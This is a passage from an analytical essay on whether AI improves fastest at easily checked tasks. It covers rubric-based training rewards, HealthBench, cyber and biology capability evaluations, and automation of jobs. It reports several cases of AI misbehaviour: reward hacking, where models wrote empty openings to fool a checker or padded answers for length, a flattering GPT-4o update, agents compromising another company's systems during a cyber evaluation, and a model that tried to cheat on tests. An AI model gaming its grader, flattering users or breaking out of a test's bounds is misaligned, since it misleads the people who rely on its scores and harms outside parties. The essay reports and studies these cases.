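| Explains why the first dose should be only partial | 4 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 units | 3 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 11/20 = 0.55 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

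The answer that could harm the patient earns the higher reward, so training on these five criteria would make such answers more common. The original rubric has two more criteria, one about the danger of overcorrection. With all seven, and the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the cautious answer scores higher, 0.49 to 0.45. Leaving out one criterion can therefore reverse what a model learns, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

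Rubrics also allow partial credit, which an answer key usually doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer key is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models' answers to health questions. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, and answers lose points for harmful advice.

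OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That makes it a reasonable substitute for a single doctor, but doctors disagree often enough that a model trained on GPT-4.1's grades would still get a noisy reward.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 36.6 on its hardest questions. OpenAI now prefers HealthBench Professional, a newer test of work that clinicians do. Astra scored 64.7 on it, and Vellum lists 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

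Doctors did worse on the newer test, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026. Answers they wrote with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. But OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it, and doctors may leave out points that would earn credit because they consider them obvious.

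AI mastered medical exams first, as we would expect if it masters easily verified tasks sooner. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin scored 100% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams. Astra's 64.7 is on a different scale, so it doesn't mean that about a third of its answers were wrong.

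HealthBench scores are also a poor guide to progress. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on the original test in May 2025. More than a year later, Astra scored 56.9%, before any adjustment for the length of its answers. Changes in marking or answer length could explain the lower score. OpenAI also believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between leading models' scores reflect inconsistent marking more than the quality of their answers.

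### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o turn each answer into a rubric. The Qwen model attempted each question 16 times, a smaller OpenAI model graded the attempts against the rubric, and the researchers used the grades to train the Qwen model with GRPO.

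In the best version of this method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. On HealthBench, this version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training in which the grader simply marked each answer from 1 to 10. The version that added up separate verdicts, as in the worked example, scored slightly lower than the best one.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the gain came from.

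| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model could write rubrics about as useful as the doctors' when it had a reference answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics were barely more useful than a reference answer alone. The training still depended on expert knowledge written down in advance, much like an answer key in mathematics.

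OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so part of the medical gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. The science results are stronger evidence of real learning because the test had an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on rubrics for science questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain marks.

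A rubric can also help while a model is answering. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the model that could see the rubric steered the early part of each answer, and scores on difficult HealthBench questions rose by up to 26.5%. But patients' questions don't come with a rubric, so the result is better evidence of the value of the rubric's information than of how well the model would do in practice.

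### Reports with changing rubrics

Rubrics are harder to write for research reports because nobody knows in advance everything a good search might find. DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to search the web and write long reports with citations through reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, a method its developers described in November 2025.

During training, another model compared several of DR Tulu's reports on the same question and wrote new criteria that separated the better reports from the worse ones. Some criteria rewarded useful information that the earlier rubric had missed, and others penalised tricks such as copying long passages from sources. The developers dropped criteria that no longer distinguished between reports, because they give GRPO no training signal.

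DR Tulu's developers reported that it outperformed other open systems and matched or beat several commercial ones on four tests of long answers, including HealthBench. Models also graded those tests, so the results show that training with changing rubrics can raise model graders' scores, but they don't show how much experts would trust the reports.

### Checking against an expert's answer

Many questions in medicine or economics have a short correct answer that people can word in different ways. A program that looks for an exact match would reject "heart attack" if the answer key contained "myocardial infarction", but a language model can recognise that the two terms mean the same thing.

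Yi Su and colleagues found in 2025 that only 60.3% of mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that fixed rules could check, as Ball (2025) reports in *CAPE*. For complex questions from many fields, the share was 45.4%. In medicine, chemistry, economics and education, different language models largely agreed on whether an attempt was right when experts had written reference answers. A checking model with 7 billion parameters could supply rewards across these fields without separate human marking for each one.

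Grading with models makes many more questions checkable, but comparing an answer with an expert's is much easier than judging it with no expert answer to consult. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The method works best for questions with one short correct answer, and many of the questions patients ask their doctors don't have one.

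### Better at mathematics after training on chat

Rubrics and model checkers supply rewards for tasks without a simple answer key. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an answer key matters even in mathematics. It separately varies the questions a model practises on and the source of its rewards. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both at once, so nobody could tell which made the difference.

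They started each main run with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Every run used 5,000 prompts, went through them 15 times and used the same optimiser, PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The prompts came from one of three sources:

- **Mathematics:** competition problems with an answer key.
- **Mixed subjects:** questions with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering, with some in business, economics and history.
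- **Chat:** everyday requests, such as recommending affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

The reward came from an answer key, a small model that compared the final answer with the reference, or a reward model that was not given a reference answer. The table shows results for MATH500 (the competition problems used in the random-reward experiments), AIME exams from 2024 to 2026, the programming test HumanEval, and AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, after adjusting for length.

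| Prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Mixed subjects | Model comparing answers | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
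| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat raised MATH500 scores 93% as much as training with an answer key did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. It also improved conversation far more. Training on more checkable questions probably would not have closed that gap in conversation. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many questions from mixed subjects, with a model checking its answers, scored only 30.3 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

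The chat-trained model improved well beyond its starting mathematics score of 71.6 without a checker. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may give higher scores to correct answers and sound reasoning. People tend to prefer right answers, so a model trained on their choices could learn to reward good reasoning in general.

Another explanation is that the starting model already had most of the ability, and many kinds of training could bring it out. The experiments with random rewards also support this explanation. In Yin's study, training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4, and training on 5,000 raised it only to 79.2. Over the same range, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8 to 61.2. The starting model also solved a third of the AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 36.7% after chat training and 38.9% after training with the answer key.

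Neither explanation shows that a reward model could replace an answer key in a much longer run. Each of Yin's runs used about 61,000 attempts, roughly 1% as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero training. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose by more than 60 percentage points, while the largest AIME gain in the table is 6.6 points. An answer key may matter much more once a model has to learn to solve problems it rarely or never solved before.

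The chat-trained model did slightly worse on the hardest competition problems, scoring 11.7 on the AIME, compared with 14.3 for the model trained with an answer key. Even that deficit is uncertain, because two runs of another configuration that differed only in their random seeds scored 1.5 points apart. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the chat-trained version scored higher on the AIME, 15.7 to 13.5. A small Llama model showed the same broad pattern, but the researchers did not test models close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

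The conversation scores depend heavily on which language model judges the answers. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, chat training scored 31.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training with an answer key. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the scores fell to 21.9 for chat training and 8.9 for answer-key training, a lead of 13 points. The order stayed the same, but no people judged the answers.

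Developers can combine different kinds of reward. When Yin and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics with the answer key and then on chat with the reward model, it scored 83.2 on MATH500, better than after either stage alone. But it scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, well below the 61.2 from chat training alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, also describes a study in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

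### Learning what the grader likes

The main objection to model graders is reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that the grader scores highly instead of answers an expert would approve. Length is the simplest example, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. In OpenAI's results on HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 before adjustment with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and Astra scored 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. After adjustment, Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5. Training on the unadjusted score would therefore reward length, and OpenAI warns that longer answers can raise scores without being more useful or safer.

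The grader sometimes rewards answers with no content. In July 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a training run in which a language model checked attempts against reference answers, as in Su's work. The model in training had largely stopped solving the problems and instead wrote short openings such as "Thought process:". The checker often accepted these as correct, and sometimes even a single colon, so rewards stayed high. Zhao and colleagues added such empty responses, labelled as wrong, to the checker's training data, which made it much harder to fool.

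Experts may notice problems that other measures miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the update had done well on automatic evaluations and in trials with users, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubtful ideas. Training on user ratings had the same weakness as training on a model grader's scores, since people often like answers that are bad for them.

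Developers have tried penalising length, adding criteria for known tricks (as DR Tulu's developers did), and testing the results with a grader that played no part in the training. Each remedy helps only with the preferences it covers. Penalising length doesn't stop flattery, and a second grader may share the first one's mistakes.

The most direct way to test the rubric scores is to ask experts. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, OpenAI had a panel of doctors compare GPT-5.5 Instant's answers with other doctors' answers. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the model's answers higher for accuracy, communication and completeness. This suggests that the high rubric scores don't just reflect the grader's taste. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself and has not published the results for outside review. To show that a rise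 in HealthBench scores means better answers, it would also need to have doctors compare successive models.

### The universal verifier

In summer 2025 rumours spread that OpenAI had developed a "universal verifier", which would make reinforcement learning work in every field. With such a grader, the difference between checkable and uncheckable tasks would no longer help much in predicting which tasks AI masters first. By spring 2026 nothing concrete had been released, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

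OpenAI could still be using a broad grader in its own training without selling it. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but its report on the model doesn't describe the graders. A universal verifier should help progress on hard-to-check work catch up with progress in mathematics and programming. Such catching up would be ambiguous evidence of a universal verifier, because Yin's results suggest that skills can also carry over between the two kinds of work.

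## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are two of the dangers that governments and AI developers watch most closely. If AI learns fastest where checking is easy, it should improve faster at attacking computers than at helping someone make a biological weapon. A model grader can mark a written medical answer in seconds, but somebody has to carry out a laboratory procedure to find out whether it works.

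### Minutes on a computer, weeks in a laboratory

In capture the flag, a common cybersecurity exercise, a tester hides a secret string on a computer, where an attacker should not be able to reach it. A model that returns the string has broken in. A program can check the string at once and restore the computer for the next attempt. Longer exercises count the steps completed, so a failed attack can still earn partial credit.

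Laboratory results can be clear too, since an instrument can count the living cells in a sample. But a result may take weeks, every attempt uses up materials, and a failure often doesn't show which of many steps went wrong. As with robots, repeating the attempt is a bigger obstacle than checking the result. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts. If a developer ran that many, 1,000 at a time, it would take 37 days with ten-minute simulated attacks and about 200 years with two-week experiments.

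Checks on cyberattacks have their own weaknesses. A model may break in through a different flaw from the one being tested, and OpenAI found that one public grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had discovered. A model that is good at hacking can also attack the system that runs the test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents taking a cyber evaluation compromised another company's systems. OpenAI then built tests with a similar opportunity to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of them, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

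### Two doubling times and a 32-step network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability with time horizons, as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. This raises the implied growth per year from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold.

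Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because its test had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

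AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, or about 20 hours of a person's work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could be luck, since a model with a constant 45% success rate would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second network in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished that network before.

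Both networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders, and a model lost nothing by setting off alarms.

OpenAI classifies dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the level above High. A model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level.

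The strongest evidence came from tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and built working attacks. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but gave Astra no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build the browser attack against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends partly on what counts as well protected. Its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer, since Sol solved only 34 of the same challenges.

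Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated how dangerous Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This may be a good reason to doubt that Mythos was exceptional, but it also means two companies had reached a similar level, as one would expect if the whole field were improving quickly.

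### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for parts of the work of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and leading language models, and the rest could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

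Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The results are compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

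Other results suggest a modest benefit. On growing cells, the task that most people managed, 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without, and those with the models succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis of all the tasks together and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

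The participants' experience helps explain the small benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Language models also gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices had little chance of noticing. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much Astra would help a novice. AISI has found larger effects elsewhere. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Planning is only part of the work, but AISI also reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory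 tasks.

AI helps more with biology tasks done on a computer than with experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the study had only 57 participants. The contrast with Hong's trial fits the forecast, since answers on a computer are quicker to check than experiments. But the gap might exist even if both kinds of task were equally easy to check, because a novice can copy a model's answers but still needs manual skill to do an experiment.

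### Why biology reached the High level first

OpenAI's own classifications seem to contradict the forecast. OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025, about seven months before it did so for cyber. Anthropic was also worried about biology early, and released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons.

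One explanation is that models did become capable in biology first. People have written a great deal about laboratory methods, and models could learn from this writing in pretraining, much as they learned to persuade. On a set of 322 questions about why virology experiments had gone wrong, Astra scored 56%, compared with 31% for a virologist at about the 80th percentile.

Precaution is another possible explanation for the order. A biological attack could be so harmful that developers may act before they are sure a model is dangerous. OpenAI calls Astra's High classification precautionary and says further laboratory trials might change it. OpenAI also scored the model cautiously. On one test of practical knowledge, Astra got 63% of the questions right, below the experts' 80%, but OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. However, OpenAI also presented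 its first High classification in cyber as a precaution, so precaution explains the order only if OpenAI was more cautious about biology.

The two High levels also set different standards. For biology, a model has to give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. For cyber, the standard in the 2025 version of the framework was automating attacks or removing obstacles to carrying them out at scale. A model could plausibly become a useful adviser before it could do much of the work alone.

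Finally, OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology use questions with known answers. A program can instantly mark the multiple-choice ones, and answers to the rest need only be compared with an expert's short answer. If models learned to answer such questions early, as the verifiability claim predicts, then the early High classification reflects progress on the part of biology that is easiest to check.

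This makes the claim defensible, but only for particular tasks, not whole fields. A forecaster in 2024 who compared "cyber" with "biology" would have got the order of the first warnings wrong. Getting it right would have required knowing that developers would judge biology largely by written questions and set the threshold at helping a novice.

Precaution and question tests together probably explain most of the order in which models reached the first level, High, because the best laboratory evidence from the same summer found at most a modest benefit. The second level, Critical, came first in cyber, as the claim predicts. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber in seven months, but had not reached Critical in biology more than a year after reaching High there. This is only rough evidence about speed, because the steps between levels may not be equal in the two fields.

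Anthropic's thresholds show a similar delay in biology. CB-1 is significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare expertise needed for new ones. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and that September it came to the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's report on that model and Mythos 5, calls the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

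Judging whether a model has reached the CB-2 threshold is itself hard to check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises its dependence on slow, subjective assessments by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. A model could therefore approach the threshold some time before anyone was confident that it had.

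### The same two models in both fields

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in both fields, which allows a more direct comparison than the levels do. Percentages are shares of tasks solved or questions answered correctly, except for the rebuilt models, where they are shares of the published performance. The last three rows use other scales, where higher is better.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
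|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular) | 15% | 38% |
| Cyber | Attacking 22 software components | 5% | 45% |
| Cyber | Analysing programs without their source code, in up to four attempts | 69% | 99% |
| Biology | Rebuilding published AI models for biology | 69% | 83% |
| Biology | Answering questions about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology | Predicting results of viral-vector experiments | 0.53 | 0.53 |
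| Biology | Predicting results of protein experiments | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Biology | Predicting results of virus–host experiments | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Astra made large gains on all three cyber tests. In biology its clearest gain was on rebuilding AI models, which is mostly programming, and two of the three scores for predicting experiments barely moved. (For the rebuilding test, the evaluators used versions of Astra and possibly Sol that had been trained not to refuse, so that comparison may be less clean.)

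These results support the forecast about speed but complicate the reason for it. A program can check the predictions as quickly as it can confirm a break-in, because the laboratory results already exist. If fast checking were enough, Astra should have improved at the predictions too. One likely obstacle is that developers have far fewer examples to train on than in programming, because each correct answer requires an experiment. Another is that the information given to the model may not be enough to predict the result well, however much it trains.

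### How much checking explains

Developers train their models heavily on code, and much cyber work consists of reading, writing and running code. Cyber ability could therefore grow quickly even if nobody trained a model on simulated attacks. The growth rates fit this explanation. AISI calculates that METR's horizon for software doubled about every 4.2 months over roughly the same period, close to the 4.7 months for cyber.

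Coding may well have improved quickly because code is easy to test, as defenders of the claim can reply. If so, progress in cyberattacks is largely the same success counted twice, not independent evidence for the claim. To learn whether the ease of checking attacks matters in itself, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same code and let only one practise attacks.

Cyber tasks that are hard to check would also help test the claim. A real attacker often can't tell whether the defenders have noticed, so staying hidden is harder to confirm than a break-in. In Irregular's short challenges, Astra succeeded 100% of the time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but 52% of the time at evasion. The claim predicts this order, but the evasion challenges may have been harder, and Irregular could score all the challenges, including those on evasion.

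The comparison between the fields is also weak because AISI's cyber tests measure what a model does by itself, while Hong's trial measured how much models help people. A fair cyber equivalent of Hong's trial would give novices a language model and ask them to break into a network. Nobody has published a doubling time for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues measured once, over one summer, and calculating a growth rate takes at least two measurements. There is strong evidence that models' cyber abilities have grown fast, but the claim that their biology abilities have grown more slowly rests mostly on question tests, predictions and companies' judgements.

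### Automated laboratories and simulators

Laboratory robots could remove some obstacles to practice in biology. They can work day and night, repeat a step exactly, and record what they did, which makes failures easier to explain. Language models are already learning to direct such equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. A benchmark called *Words to World* (2026) includes an automated biology laboratory in which the model receives only camera images and must handle deliberately introduced faults. The software checks that each operation is allowed, but hides the true state of the containers and the exact test for success from the model.

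Robots cannot make cells grow faster, however, and this delay limits training more than the number of attempts does, because each training step depends on the results of the one before. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took two weeks of experiments, the run would take 400 years, even with unlimited robots working in parallel. Developers would need a method that learns in far fewer steps, as Luo's robots did with human demonstrations and corrections.

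Researchers already use simulators to avoid the wait. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that designs experiments and revises its theories based on the results, but so far it works with simulators instead of real laboratories. Its developers warn that it could produce a plausible but wrong theory.

A simulated computer network can run the same software as a real one, so an attack that works in the simulation has a good chance of working outside it. Simulators of living cells are much less accurate, and training a model against one risks reward hacking. OpenAI ran into the problem of inaccurate simulators in a biology test that asked models to design DNA sequences and used another AI system to predict how well each design would work. It is retiring the test because a higher score might only mean that a model had learned to copy the predictor's mistakes.

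Automated laboratories may help AI more by producing results it can learn to predict than by letting it practise experiments directly. Each experiment has to run only once, and developers can then check any number of predictions against the result. If robots produced millions of such results, predicting them could become as easy to practise as competition mathematics, though carrying out the experiments would still be slow.

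## Jobs and workplace tasks

Karpathy thinks verifiability is the best predictor of which whole jobs, as well as which single tasks, AI will master first. If he is right, AI should take over payroll and data entry long before strategy and management.

Easy checking could lead to automation in two ways. Developers can train a model more easily on work that a program can grade, and employers can trust a model more easily when somebody can quickly confirm each result. These two conditions usually occur together, but not always. A hospital's archive may hold thousands of old scans along with the biopsy results that settled each case, which developers can use to grade a model's readings during training. A new scan has no biopsy result yet, so the model's reading of it is still hard to check. Conversely, no program can reliably grade a thank-you letter, but a manager can approve one in seconds.

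### An index of trainable jobs

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, ranked 894 US occupations by how easily developers could use reinforcement learning to train AI on their tasks. They took nearly 18,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and had a language model score them. Tasks that require a body scored zero, which ruled out 44% of them. The model marked the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can verify the result, how cheaply a computer can simulate the work, and how soon feedback arrives. The marks are combined as follows:

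score = (average of the eight marks − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on the important tasks. Data entry keyers had the highest score, 76, followed closely by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Tax preparers scored 71, and dishwashers and stonemasons scored zero.

The ranking differs from older ones, which measured how much a job overlaps with what language models can already do. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score higher than they did in those, because their work has clear outcomes and a computer can simulate it. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists score lower.

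This forecast is about training in general, and verifiability is only one of its eight features. A task with the lowest possible mark for verification and the highest for everything else would score 87.5, well above any occupation in the ranking. The features also tend to rise and fall together, so it would be hard to tell which one mattered even if the forecast came true. Two other language models produced very similar rankings, but that shows only that the models agree. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink add that their index does not predict net employment, which also depends on costs and demand for the work.

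### What it costs to trust the output

A power company might keep its operators even if a model could do their work, because the company has to be sure the model is right. The Straits Times article *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes two economics papers about this problem.

In the first, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that safe automation has to meet two conditions. The AI must cost less than a worker, and checking its output must cost less than the employer is willing to pay for the check. They model the second cost like this:

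cost of checking = checker's wage × time until mistakes show / checker's experience

A programming mistake may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Experienced people check work faster, but they also earn more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the wage, the check costs 50% more.

Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They expect competition to push firms into using AI there anyway. They also note that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Since developers had no reliable automatic checker for chat or images, this early success supports the explanation based on trust better than the one based on training.

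The second paper, by the economist Joshua Gans, compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some sturdy and some wobbly. Someone who can't tell which are wobbly may sensibly decide not to cross. Tawil (2026) similarly argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that people often have to check all of a model's work even if it is right 99% of the time. If they knew where the errors were likely to be, they could check only those parts.

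Employers also don't make every decision about checking themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to AI, or hand it over and check the result. Suppose the worker gains 8 points if the task succeeds, loses 6 if it fails, and spends 3 points of effort to do it alone. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The employer gains 14 points from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. (Apart from the 3 points, these are values that Huang and colleagues use in their own illustration.)

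A worker who does the task alone can expect 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5 points. The table compares this with the other options. In the last row, the worker spends about 0.65 points on checking, catches 56% of the AI's mistakes, and redoes those tasks.

| How the worker does the task | Chance of success | Worker's points | Employer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| With AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
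| With AI, checked | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

A worker who is good at checking will choose the last option, which is also best for the employer. A worker who would have to give up one point to catch 17% of the mistakes, and would gain only 0.44 points from the corrections, will rationally not check at all. That worker still does better than before, but the employer does worse than without AI. Huang and colleagues treat skill at checking as a trait of the worker, but a task that was easier to check would have the same effect as greater skill.

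Under both models, employers have a good reason to automate checkable work first. But the models also explain why people may hand over work that nobody checks properly, which weakens the forecast.

### Thousands of tasks marked by workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured how well AI does ordinary office tasks, most of which have no answer key. They started with tasks from O*NET and kept those on which they estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time. One task is to write three itemised restaurant bills with the right taxes, which takes about five minutes, and another is to design a leadership programme for a factory's junior staff, which takes a week.

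Each of 41 models could write up to 700 words per task. People who had worked in the relevant occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without changes.

In a preliminary version from March 2026, using more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models' success rate on three-to-four-hour tasks rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. In the July version, using 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations, they estimated a rise from about 60% to just over 70% on 90-minute tasks. Adjusted for length, that would be roughly 58% to 68% on three-to-four-hour tasks, so the larger sample suggests a higher starting point and a smaller gain.

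Success depended little on task length. A model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a certain length would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On METR's software and research tasks, the second figure would be about 34%. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but because length matters so little, a gain of only two percentage points in the success rate is enough to double that length.

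Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most kinds of job. This progress doesn't seem to closely follow ease of checking, though the study grouped its tasks by job family rather than by how easy they were to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give an average score for some of those families.

| Job family | Trainability score | AI success rate | Average task length |
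|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 56.1 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 53.2 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 50.4 | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 11.7 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 11.0 | 68.0% | 4.5 hours |
| Construction and extraction | 7.6 | 68.4% | 12.1 hours |

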